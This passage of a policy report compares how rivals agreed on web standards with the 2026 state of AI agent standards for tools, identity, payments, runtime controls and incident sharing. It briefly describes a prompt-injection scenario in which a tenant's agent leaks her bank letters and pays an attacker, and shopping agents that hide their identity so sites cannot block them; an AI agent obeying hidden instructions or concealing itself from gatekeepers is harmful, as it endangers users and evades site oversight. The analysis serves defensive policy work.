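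Here too, working products came before the standard. Google and Yubico, a maker of security keys, had developed keys that plug into a computer, and the FIDO Alliance published a standard for them in 2014. A year later FIDO submitted a broader design to the W3C, which finished the resulting standard, WebAuthn, in March 2019. By then Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's Edge supported it, and Apple, which did not join the FIDO Alliance until 2020, was testing it in Safari.

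The platform owners agreed on a common format for the messages that pass between a website, a browser and a device. Each gave up the chance to make websites depend on its own login format, but kept its own devices, accounts and systems for storing passkeys. The common format also made adoption worthwhile for websites, because adding one login method let them reach customers of every large platform.

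WebAuthn lets a website set a minimum level of security through a feature called attestation, in which a device can give the website cryptographic proof of what kind of device it is. A bank could use this to accept only devices that keep keys in protected hardware. The standard leaves that decision to the bank, which can also continue to accept passwords.

A similar division of labour might work for agents, with a common credential format and each bank deciding which agents to trust. But the technical problem is different, because WebAuthn proves that a person approved a login at that moment, while an agent may need to prove that its user authorised a purchase hours earlier, up to a set price.

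### Conditions behind the agreements

The rivals could expect a larger market from all four agreements. Shops wouldn't have sold much online if each browser had needed its own encryption, and site owners didn't want to write every page twice. But the prospect of a larger market can't have been enough on its own. XHTML was also supposed to benefit the whole web, and it failed even though a consortium and most of the workshop supported it.

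XHTML lacked the support of the companies whose browsers had to display it. The successful standards all had either working software or browser makers committed to building it, so rivals could argue about something that already existed. HTML 3.0 and XHTML 2 began as plans for what browsers ought to do, and both failed. These are only a few cases, but they match what happened earlier with OSI.

Web standards also needed the agreement of only a few companies. Two browser makers could settle the encryption dispute at a single meeting, and four engine makers decided the future of HTML. There are more agent developers, but many agents run on models from a handful of laboratories, and those laboratories could play a similar role if they agreed.

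Royalty-free terms helped rivals trust a design they hadn't written. In 1993, CERN let companies build on the web without a licence. Microsoft later refused to join the early WHATWG over patent concerns. TLS is a partial exception, because it spread even though many early products used RSA, an encryption method patented in the United States until September 2000.

These conditions apply mainly to interoperability standards. Google's representative at the W3C, in an interview for the Chromium project, describes web standards as a way to "codify how to make interoperability happen". HTML fits that description. TLS and WebAuthn are security standards, but they also had to work between different companies' products. A company that adopted them protected its own customers, and an online shop that encrypted card numbers could expect more sales. Agent developers gain much less from many of the restrictions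 on their agents.

XHTML's strict treatment of errors was the closest thing in these cases to a common rule that put those who followed it at a disadvantage. It might have made the web tidier for everyone in the long run, but any browser that enforced it on existing pages would have lost users to one that displayed them. Browser makers faced the same incentive as in the security game, and they refused to adopt the rule.

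## Web rules that rivals stalled or powerful firms imposed

Several other web rules asked companies to accept a burden mainly for the benefit of users or strangers, as many agent security norms would. Two W3C privacy standards failed because websites could misuse or ignore them, and a proposal to protect security researchers also failed at the W3C. Rules on website certificates and card payments succeeded because powerful firms made other companies follow them.

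### False declarations under P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C published in 2002, let a website describe its privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. The shortest version, called a compact policy, was a string of three- and four-letter codes, each standing for a practice such as telemarketing. Microsoft gave websites a strong reason to use compact policies by making Internet Explorer 6 to 8 check them when deciding whether to accept cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor). By default, the browser rejected any cookie from a third party, such as an advertising company, that came without a compact policy.

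Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, used software to check the compact policies of 33,139 websites for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, and found errors in 11,176 (33.7%). Amazon's policy consisted of the single meaningless code "AMZN", and a year earlier Facebook's had been "HONK". Internet Explorer's default settings would still have let through the cookies of 98% of the sites with faulty policies, because the browser checked only for combinations of codes that it classed as unacceptable and ignored any code it didn't recognise.

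Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid policy as a workaround for a technical problem with the browser, and Leon and colleagues found that exact policy 2,756 times. A technical blog had recommended another string because it got cookies past any privacy setting, and they found that one 4,360 times. Software could detect no errors in it, so they looked for the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They could not find a policy for half of the sites, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the codes.

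The sample was not random. Most of the sites came from a privacy search engine's records, and a few companies that hosted many sites accounted for a large share of the errors. When Leon and colleagues counted each domain name's policy only once, the error rate fell to 23.7%. But they also missed well-formed policies that were untrue, so the share of misleading policies was probably higher than the share with errors. Outside certification did little to help, since TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 134 of the sites with faulty policies.

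Cranor (2002), who chaired the W3C group that wrote P3P, was already criticising a proposed compact policy that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but included an extra code that effectively meant "just kidding". She called it a clear violation of the specification and noted that many people thought the FTC would consider it deceptive. Regulators from several countries agreed that year that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over one.

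Microsoft could block cookies on a huge scale because Internet Explorer was the dominant browser for most of this period. But it didn't check whether websites' declarations were true, so websites had a reason to write whatever the filter would accept. Leon and colleagues thought a stricter filter would have reduced the errors they could detect, but might have encouraged others that were harder to find. Agent protocols that rely on toolmakers to declare which of their tools are dangerous could have the same problem.

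### Do Not Track

In 2007 ten consumer groups asked for a national "Do Not Track" list, modelled on the US register of people who don't want telemarketing calls. The idea became a browser setting that sends a short signal with each request for a page. Browser makers began to add it in late 2010, and a W3C working group first met in September 2011. The group planned one document on how to send the signal and another on what websites had to do when they received it.

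For a while, the main parties seemed close to a deal. At a White House event in February 2012, the major browser makers agreed to offer the setting, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), written by the group's two chairs. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising associations, said it expected to add browser signals to its own opt-out programme within nine months.

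Microsoft then announced, at the end of May, that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user switched it off. Advertisers objected that a default signal didn't express the user's choice. The working group agreed in June that browsers shouldn't send it by default, but Microsoft kept its setting, and in October Yahoo said it would ignore signals from Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers could afford to honor the signal from the few people who went looking for a privacy setting, but honoring a default on the computers of hundreds of millions of people would have cost them far more. It would also have cost Google, which depended on advertising, more than Microsoft. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

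The larger dispute was about what the signal required. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about anyone who sent it. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data and at first offered to stop showing those people ads based on their browsing. In the summer of 2013, according to MediaPost, they withdrew that offer and proposed that companies "de-identify" the data instead. Perkins Coie's *An uncertain future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that under this proposal, companies would have kept fewer records of the exact pages someone visited but could still have recorded that she was, for example, interested in travel.

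The advertisers also wanted exceptions that would have let them keep detailed browsing records. Some said they needed the records for years to detect fraud. Others said they needed them for a year to prove that they had shown the ads their clients paid for, or for up to seven years for accounting. Consumer advocates doubted that a rule with these exceptions would change much. In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertisers' text as "at odds with our chartered aims and the weight of group consensus" (quoted in W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*).

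The DAA left the group on 17 September. Mastria (2013) complained in the withdrawal letter that after two years the group had not even agreed on a definition of "tracking". He repeated an earlier objection that the W3C existed to settle "complex technology issues, not complex public policy matters". He also accused Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, of abandoning proper procedure. Swire (2013) replied within hours that the group had spent months on the DAA's proposals, and that people who lose on substance often blame the procedure.

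Swire is more convincing on procedure, because some of the DAA's opponents had given up too. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher who wanted a strict standard, had resigned over the summer because he saw no path to consensus. Swire himself no longer saw any standard that both sides would actively support. The DAA also preferred its own existing opt-out programme, because it could write the rules. Some advertising associations stayed in the W3C group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, but they couldn't bring the rest of the industry with them.

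W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) notes that all the major browsers could send the signal by then. But too few websites acted on it, and Jia (2019) announced on 17 January 2019 that the W3C had closed the group because "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. The University of Oxford (2020) points out that websites could combine the setting with other browser details to identify a user, so turning it on could make someone easier to track. Apple had meanwhile begun to restrict tracking cookies in Safari, a step that did not require advertisers' agreement.

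### Global Privacy Control and the law behind it

A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched a replacement for Do Not Track, called Global Privacy Control, in October 2020. The two are technically almost the same, each a short signal that a browser sends with every request. The difference is that California law gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat such a signal as a request to stop. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state claims, including one that it had ignored the signal. Several other states now require businesses to honour such signals, and a California law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer one from January 2027.

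The legislature had also already defined what an opt-out meant, which the W3C group had failed to do. Its definition was narrower than privacy advocates had wanted. A website that receives the signal may still record what a visitor does and use that information for its own purposes, but it may not sell the information or share it for certain kinds of advertising. Businesses below the law's size thresholds are exempt, and the signal may do nothing for users in states or countries without such a law.

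### The vote on security researchers

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a browser interface for playing copy-protected video. A streaming site uses it to pass an encrypted film to a decryption module in the browser, and the module's maker keeps its workings secret. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification, and the major browsers supported EME before the W3C finished it.

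Security researchers worried about American copyright law, which restricts breaking digital locks even when nobody copies anything illegally. A researcher could be sued for taking a decryption module apart to look for flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had joined the W3C, proposed that members promise not to sue anyone under this restriction unless the person had also done something else unlawful, such as infringing copyright. It modelled the promise on the W3C's royalty-free patent policy.

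In July 2017 Berners-Lee, as the W3C's director, decided to publish EME without the promise. The EFF appealed to the members, who had never before voted on such an appeal. They upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published EME as a standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

The members voted on whether to publish EME, so the result is only a rough measure of support for protecting researchers. Some of the 108 may have liked the promise but accepted the W3C's argument that companies would use copy protection anyway, and that a W3C version had at least gone through reviews for privacy and accessibility. That argument was probably correct, since the software was already in people's browsers, which also meant the W3C had little to bargain with. The promise would have taken away a legal threat that film and software companies valued, and most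 of the benefit would have gone to researchers and viewers who had no vote. If agent developers had to promise not to sue outsiders who test their products, the burdens and benefits would be divided in much the same way.

### Shorter lifetimes for website certificates

Each browser maker keeps a list of the certificate authorities it trusts, and its browser warns users against visiting an HTTPS site whose certificate comes from anyone else. Browser makers and certificate authorities negotiate common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal passes only with two thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers, so either group can block it.

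Members of the CA/Browser Forum argued for years about how long a certificate should last. The facts a certificate vouches for can change before it expires, as when a domain name changes hands, and browsers cannot reliably learn that an authority has cancelled a certificate. Until 2020 a certificate could last 825 days, and an authority could issue it based on checks that were already 825 days old. The Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) therefore calculated that a mistake might take four and a half years to disappear from the system.

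A proposal in 2017 to cut the limit from 39 months to 13 failed. Opposition did not come only from certificate authorities. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot* quotes Microsoft, voting as a browser maker, which agreed with the aim but thought the period "too short to be workable". Google tried again in 2019, and this time every browser maker that voted was in favour. The table compares that vote with one held in 2025:

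| Proposal | Authorities: yes | no | abstained | Browser makers: yes | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: cut the limit from 825 days to about a year | 11 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025: cut it from 398 days to 47 by March 2029 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

In 2019 only 35% of the authorities that took a side voted yes, and the proposal failed. Bailey (2019), explaining in *Ballot SC22* why the authority Entrust Datacard opposed it, argued that the browser makers had described hypothetical problems without a full security analysis. He also cited a survey by DigiCert, another authority, in which 81% of the customers who replied opposed the change and 70% had no automated way to replace certificates. DigiCert said it had 545 responses, in a message that Sleevi (2019) quoted in the same discussion. The survey is little evidence of whether shorter lifetimes would make the web safer, but it does show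 who expected the extra work, namely website owners who would have to replace certificates by hand more often. These owners could complain to the authorities that sold them the certificates.

Apple ended the dispute at a meeting in February 2020 by announcing that it would use its own list of trusted authorities to enforce a 398-day limit on the lifetime of certificates issued from 1 September (CA/Browser Forum, *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava*, 2020). Google's representative supported the move. Entrust told customers in *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) that Safari would not trust longer certificates, and that Apple's systems might stop trusting the authority that issued them. An authority that lost Apple's trust would lose far more than it could earn by selling longer certificates, so the penalty was large enough to change its behaviour.

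Safari had less than a fifth of the browser market at the time. Apple could still impose the limit because a website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor, and few site owners would accept an error message on every iPhone. Chrome and Mozilla followed Apple, and the forum then adopted the limit it had voted down, as a participant recalls in a podcast by Sectigo, another certificate authority.

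The 2025 proposal also came from Apple. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gradually reduces the maximum lifetime of certificates to 47 days and the maximum age of domain name checks to 10 days. Six of the authorities that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, and three others, including Entrust, abstained. The new limits have already begun to change what authorities sell. SSL.com states in an update to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that since March 2026 its certificates have lasted 198 days.

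It is hard to tell whether the certificate authorities changed their minds or gave up. Tools that replace certificates automatically had become much more common since 2019, which made short lifetimes easier to manage. But everyone who voted in 2025 knew that Apple could act alone, as it had before. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* calls the result "effectively inevitable" once the browser makers were united, though AppViewX sells certificate management and gains from the change.

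The forum gave the companies that had to comply a chance to influence the timetable, although it could not have stopped the browser makers. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025) describes several versions of the proposal that incorporated comments from certificate authorities and their customers. Apple had given the industry a little over six months' notice in 2020, whereas the 2025 schedule runs for almost four years from the vote. The proposal also expressly allowed changes to the schedule if unexpected problems appeared.

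### How card networks enforce PCI DSS

In the early 2000s the rival card networks Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran a separate security programme, so a shop that accepted several cards could face overlapping sets of rules. In December 2004 they combined their requirements in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they founded a council to maintain it. The standard requires companies that handle card details to encrypt those details when sending them over public networks, restrict who can see them, keep logs and test their systems regularly.

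The council writes the standard but does not enforce it. Each network has contracts with the banks that process payments for merchants, and those banks have contracts with the merchants. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine its bank, which usually passes the fine on. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer take cards. The networks had little trouble agreeing on these terms because they all gained from less fraud, while merchants and their banks did most of the work of complying. Merchants have complained about this division of costs for years.

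Visa had to use financial incentives to get merchants to follow the standard. In December 2006 it announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large or medium-sized American merchant that missed deadlines in 2007. It also set aside $20 million to reward banks whose merchants complied. In January 2008 Visa reported that more than three quarters of the largest American merchants met the standard. That figure comes from Visa, which ran the programme, and relies on the merchants' annual assessments, but few voluntary schemes have reached so many companies that quickly.

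Many companies pass the annual assessment and then let their protections lapse. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, checked organisations between their annual assessments and found 55.4% of them fully compliant in 2016 and 27.9% in 2019. These were Verizon's customers, not a random sample, and a company that missed a single control counted as non-compliant. Still, the fall in compliance is a poor result for a standard that was 15 years old by 2019.

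Passing an assessment doesn't prove that a company is secure either. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed one in 2008, the same year intruders stole data on more than 100 million cards from it. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in 2009 and put it back within months, after a new assessment. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had been found compliant at the time of its breach, but investigators who search a company after a theft will usually find some control that had failed. Nobody knows how many thefts the standard has prevented, because there is no comparable group of merchants who take cards without it.

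### Who pays and who can refuse access

In the two cases where the rule held, most of the burden fell on companies other than those that imposed it. Browser makers voted for shorter certificate lifetimes, which certificate authorities and website owners would have to manage, and card networks wrote security requirements for merchants. Under Do Not Track, by contrast, advertisers were asked to give up revenue and had a say in how much. Competitors that are slow to accept a burden themselves, as in the security game, may quickly agree to place one on their suppliers or customers.

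Apple and the card networks could also refuse access, and neither lost much by threatening to. An iPhone owner who sees a certificate warning is likely to blame the website, and a shop that can't take Visa loses sales to the shop next door. The people Do Not Track was meant to protect could only stop visiting websites, which hardly anyone did. California didn't need to block access because it could enforce its rules with fines.

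The power to refuse is of little use without an easy way to detect violations. Every certificate contains its start and end dates, so a browser can automatically check on each visit whether its lifetime is within the limit. Card networks rely on assessors who visit once a year, and their standard is followed much less consistently. Under P3P, Microsoft had plenty of power to refuse but accepted websites' privacy declarations without verifying them.

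These differences affect which agent norms a gatekeeper could enforce. A bank could read the expiry date on an agent's credential and refuse any that lasted longer than an hour, much as Safari refuses certificates that last too long. It couldn't see how well the agent resists prompt injection, so it would have to trust a test. The bank might also lose customers to one that accepts any agent, unless several large banks or a card network set the same condition. Only a large customer, a cloud provider or a government could enforce rules that bind developers directly, such as a requirement to report their own incidents.

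Companies that control access choose rules that suit them, and the people affected have no vote. Apple's limit on certificates was probably good for the public, but the same control lets a company favour its own products or charge more for entry. A leading AI laboratory that blocked unsafe tools from its agents would have that power too, and toolmakers might struggle to tell a security rule from an attempt to shut out a competitor.

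## What agent developers have and have not agreed on

By early December 2026, rival developers shared working standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another. They were still drafting common rules on identity and payments. They had not agreed on a minimum level of security for all agents.

### Connecting agents to one another

Developers settled on a common way for agents to call tools when OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), but MCP did not specify how one company's agent should hand a job to another's. IBM Research launched the Agent Communication Protocol for this purpose in March 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation later that month. Google launched a competing protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April and also donated it to the Linux Foundation.

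The contest between IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and A2A was over by the end of August 2025. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) explain that IBM would stop developing ACP, contribute its technology to A2A and help its users move. Blair, who had overseen ACP at IBM, joined A2A's steering committee alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. ACP's code page, i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, has been read-only since 27 August.

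IBM had little to lose by giving way, or in Farrell and Simcoe's terms, a small vested interest. Its protocol was five months old, and IBM had built it mainly to run its own agent platform, which could switch to A2A with an adapter. The economics alone would have made a quick settlement likely, though Blair and Segal, who work for IBM and Google, describe the merger as the result of shared views.

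Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task. The first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, so that a reader can check who issued them. The AAIF took over the project in August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms among those that support A2A. Huawei uses the protocol to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps, and Tencent is integrating WeChat.

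The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the number of supporters grew from about 50 to more than 150 in a year. Both figures come from A2A's hosts, and an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. The supporters the hosts name are mostly cloud and business software companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them, although both hold top seats at the AAIF.

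A signed agent card proves who published it, but not that the agent behaves as the card claims. Xiong and colleagues point out that A2A lets agents work together without revealing their plans, tools or prompts. That makes it easier for rivals to cooperate, but harder to work out what went wrong and who is liable. If the tenant's agent passed her boiler order to a shop's agent over A2A, neither she nor her agent's developer could see whether the shop's agent had obeyed a hidden instruction. Xiong and colleagues think businesses will need fuller audit records than the protocol guarantees, and they list validating large numbers of agent cards as an open problem.

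### Identity and delegation

Within one week of April 2026, one organisation relaunched its framework for agent identity and two other groups took up the subject. The existing framework was renamed KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, on 22 April. Its backers want it to work with every agent protocol, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). A W3C group on registries and credentials for agents was also proposed on 22 April, and the FIDO Alliance announced its own work on agent identity on 28 April.

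FIDO's effort has the strongest backing, because its participants include direct rivals and FIDO has already produced a widely used login standard. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reports that members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its agent authentication group, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, which sells login software. The group wants to let users authorise an agent without giving it their passwords. A bank or shop could then confirm that the agent was acting for a particular person within set limits.

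These specifications do not exist yet. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes extensions, profiles and best practices that the group is developing, and lists none as finished. At FIDO's autumn conference, speakers were still discussing what evidence an agent should have to present. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that experts disagree about whether to adapt existing identity standards or replace them, though more of them want to adapt. The technology chief of iProov, an identity company, raised the harder problem that an agent may be able to show that its user logged in with a valid passkey without showing that she wanted the particular transaction.

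The W3C group is further from setting a standard than its name suggests, because it is a community group, which anyone can propose and join without being a W3C member. W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* states that hosting the group "does not imply endorsement" and names five people who supported its creation. The group can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards and have not gone through the member review or implementation checks required for a Recommendation. Someone who reads that "W3C is working on agent identity" could easily overestimate how much the browser makers or AI laboratories have agreed to.

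The OpenID Foundation also has a community group on agent identity. The IETF's WIMSE working group is writing rules for how programs prove their identity to one another across different companies' systems. Engineers started that work for ordinary software, but Galluzzo mentioned it among the tools people had recommended to NIST for tracing what an agent does on someone's behalf. Anyone may submit an IETF draft, and it has no official standing until the IETF approves it.

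Governments have the same gap in their own services. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's assessment of existing systems. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She rated the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built". A new ITU group on the subject scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in October but concedes that today's standards do not fully meet all of them.

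### Payments

FIDO has a second group, which works on purchases by agents. Mastercard and Visa, which compete for the same banks and shops, co-chair it. The group started with two existing designs. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets out how a user delegates a purchase and how others verify that she did. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google for keeping a shared record of what the user approved.

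With a record of this kind, the tenant's bank could have refused the deposit into the attacker's account, because she had authorised only the purchase of a boiler part, up to a set price. The record would not have stopped the agent from emailing out her bank letters, and it would not catch a bad purchase within those limits.

OpenAI instead published the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payments company Stripe in September 2025, so that people could buy from merchants inside ChatGPT. It only partly overlaps with AP2, since it mainly covers the checkout between an agent and a merchant, while AP2 concentrates on proving what the customer authorised. FIDO names only Google's and Mastercard's designs as its starting points, though OpenAI helps to chair FIDO's identity group. A merchant that wants orders from every popular agent may still have to support more than one protocol.

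The companies have a strong reason to finish. FIDO's Shikiar, writing for the World Economic Forum, cites analysts' estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions a year by 2030. He has an interest in a large forecast, and nobody can know the figure. But he also says that companies now deploying agents hesitate whenever a purchase is high-stakes. A shared way to prove an agent's authority would let them accept orders they now turn down.

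### Limits on what agents may do

Some groups are working on controls that apply while an agent runs. One example is the Agent Control Standard, which began at Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure* (Hayes, 2026) reports that Zenity released the standard in May 2026 and later donated it to OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. The article appears to be machine-written, so its details need confirmation from a better source.

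The standard defines hooks, which are points in an agent's operation where a separate program can inspect the next step and stop it. A program attached to a hook could have blocked the email to the attacker because the address was not on an approved list, but whoever runs the agent has to write that rule. A developer could support every hook without attaching a program to any of them, so the standard is closer to an interoperability standard than to a minimum security requirement.

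The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), founded in 2024, brings together the widest range of competing companies. Its more than 50 sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to the security news site SC Media. They share research and best practices and build open-source tools. In March 2026 the coalition published a paper on agent security, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the industry's joint efforts. All the leading American laboratories can evidently write security advice together, but following it is voluntary.

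Okta's Blueprint Alliance, a group of about a dozen companies, has stricter principles. An agent's access should last only as long as its task, someone should be able to trace every delegation from end to end, and a company should be able to contain a misbehaving agent instantly. These principles would make a respectable minimum standard if they were compulsory. But the members are mostly firms that sell security or business software, such as CrowdStrike, Zscaler, Salesforce and ServiceNow. OpenAI and Anthropic have not joined, and neither has Microsoft, whose login product is Okta's biggest competitor. Google's cloud division is a member, so SC Media slightly overstated the gap when it said that no developer of frontier models had joined.

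The alliance's members also gain directly from cooperating. They have committed to exchanging warnings using existing open standards. When CrowdStrike's software detects a risk, for example, Okta's could require another identity check or log the account out. Each product becomes more useful to a customer who has the others, so the alliance is weak evidence that companies will accept a restriction that doesn't increase their sales.

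### Incidents and developers' own practice

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Through SAFE, companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected, and analyse the causes together. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the backers want it to focus on learning and leave out blame and enforcement. They also want it to be governed independently, so that no single vendor controls the findings.

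Near misses may be the most useful incidents for developers to share. When an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, its developer has no breach to announce, and other companies running similar agents never hear of it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that ordinary systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because there is often no patch to issue when an agent misuses access it should not have had.

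Confidentiality should make rivals more willing to report. It would also keep most reports from the public, so the promise to notify affected organisations is the main protection for outsiders. SAFE was still a draft in August, and its backers were asking others to help write it. The proposal does not require developers to report anything.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 comes closest to a joint statement from the leading laboratories on how they secure agents. According to the brief, some developers already train models to rank their developer's instructions above a stranger's, send users to directories of vetted tools, and stop agents from automatically opening unfamiliar links that might carry stolen data. The Forum presents these as emerging practices and does not name any as a minimum.

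The Forum's reasons are partly practical. One promising safeguard is to grant each permission only when a task needs it and withdraw it immediately afterwards. A user who wants her calendar updated from her inbox every morning would have to keep renewing the agent's access or accept some exception to the rule. The Forum leaves such trade-offs to the companies that deploy agents. That is sensible for a calendar, but those companies have little reason to consider losses to third parties.

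### Agreement and what adopters gain

The following table compares what a company gains by adopting each norm with how far rivals had got by early December 2026:

| Norm | What the adopter gains | State of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for tools (MCP) | More tools for its agents | Finished and widely used |
| Common format between agents (A2A) | Work with other firms' agents | Finished and in use |
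| Proof that a user authorised a payment | Orders that shops and banks might otherwise refuse | Two designs under review at FIDO, another protocol outside it |
| Agents that identify themselves to websites | Trust from some sites, but others can block them more easily | No common rule |
| Incident reports | Warnings from rivals, in return for its own embarrassing news | Voluntary exchange proposed |
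| Required resistance to prompt injection | Some protection for its own users | No common requirement |

Developers have agreed most where a standard opens a market. This pattern fits the two games, but the table does not prove that incentives cause it. Competing developers may have no standard for resistance to prompt injection simply because nobody yet knows how to meet one.

Self-identification is a better test of whether developers will accept a shared norm, because it is technically easy. Browsers have long sent websites a short line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software requesting a page. The AI company Perplexity could have used it to tell Amazon when the agent in its Comet browser was shopping there. Perplexity chose not to, so Amazon could not use the string to block the agent, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Meta's shopping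 agent, Muse, does not identify itself on Amazon either. The obstacle in these cases was commercial, since an agent that identifies itself may lose access.

Some developers have nevertheless acted against their immediate interests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which makes it easy to block. Amazon says that its tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. The laboratories also provided their models for a public prompt injection contest that embarrassed all of them to some degree, and six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord. These steps were voluntary, and a company can reverse them when they start to drive customers away, so they show that developers will accept some burdens but not that they will bind themselves to keep them.

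Payments are a different kind of exception. The companies in this enormous market all say they want a common standard, but they don't have one. As in the protocol game, companies have more reason to hold out for their own designs when they stand to gain more, and a share of every purchase that agents make is worth far more than anything IBM gave up.

SAFE could become the strongest counterexample. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly reported their failures to an exchange that none of them controlled, rivals would have agreed to something burdensome without a law. The proposal is designed to limit that burden by leaving out publicity and penalties. Even if the companies took part, they might report only the incidents they didn't mind sharing and leave out their worst.

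### Division of work or forum shopping

A developer that wants to follow the common rules on agent security now has to track about a dozen bodies. Xiong and colleagues see this mostly as a sensible division of work, in which the protocols form layers and each solves a different problem. MCP and A2A support their view, because an agent can use MCP to reach a tool and A2A to reach another agent. The W3C community group also plans to coordinate with the Decentralized Identity Foundation, the OpenID Foundation and the IETF, and large companies such as Google take part in several bodies.

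The work on identity is less clearly divided. FIDO, the W3C group and the backers of KYA-OS all want to establish who controls an agent and what it may do. Companies have added their own proposals, such as x401, a protocol that Proof introduced in June 2026 for the same purpose. Proof claims to be the first to offer identity checks and signed authorisations for agents in a working product. Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) reports the claim without testing it. A bank can't reasonably be expected to check a different kind of credential for each of these four schemes.

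Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma for anyone writing rules in a field that already has many. A new set may improve on the old ones but adds to the confusion, while copying an existing set keeps things simple but entrenches its faults. This dilemma seems to apply to agent identity, where the existing login standards were not designed for software that decides its own next step. Some duplication is probably worth having until someone has tried the alternatives in practice.

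Forum shopping is a more serious charge, because it means choosing a standards body for its leniency. Google did take AP2 to FIDO, where it has considerable influence. It helps chair FIDO's other agent group, and its partner Mastercard chairs the one reviewing AP2. But Visa also chairs that group, and Google could have kept full control by keeping the protocol to itself. There is little sign that any developer has left a strict body for a lenient one, and none of these bodies has yet set requirements demanding enough that a developer would want to avoid them.

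The greater risk now is that each body leaves the difficult rules to another. FIDO deals with authority, A2A with messages, and OWASP's standard with where checks could go. CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum give advice. A developer could cooperate fully with all of them and still release an agent that follows instructions hidden on a shop's web page.

### Who could refuse an insecure agent

Amazon is the best-documented example so far of a company controlling which agents can use its site. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent that can send emails, fill in forms and shop. Twelve days later, GeekWire reported that Amazon had blocked it (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the site voluntarily. Customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a warning that an unauthorised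 agent was violating the company's terms.

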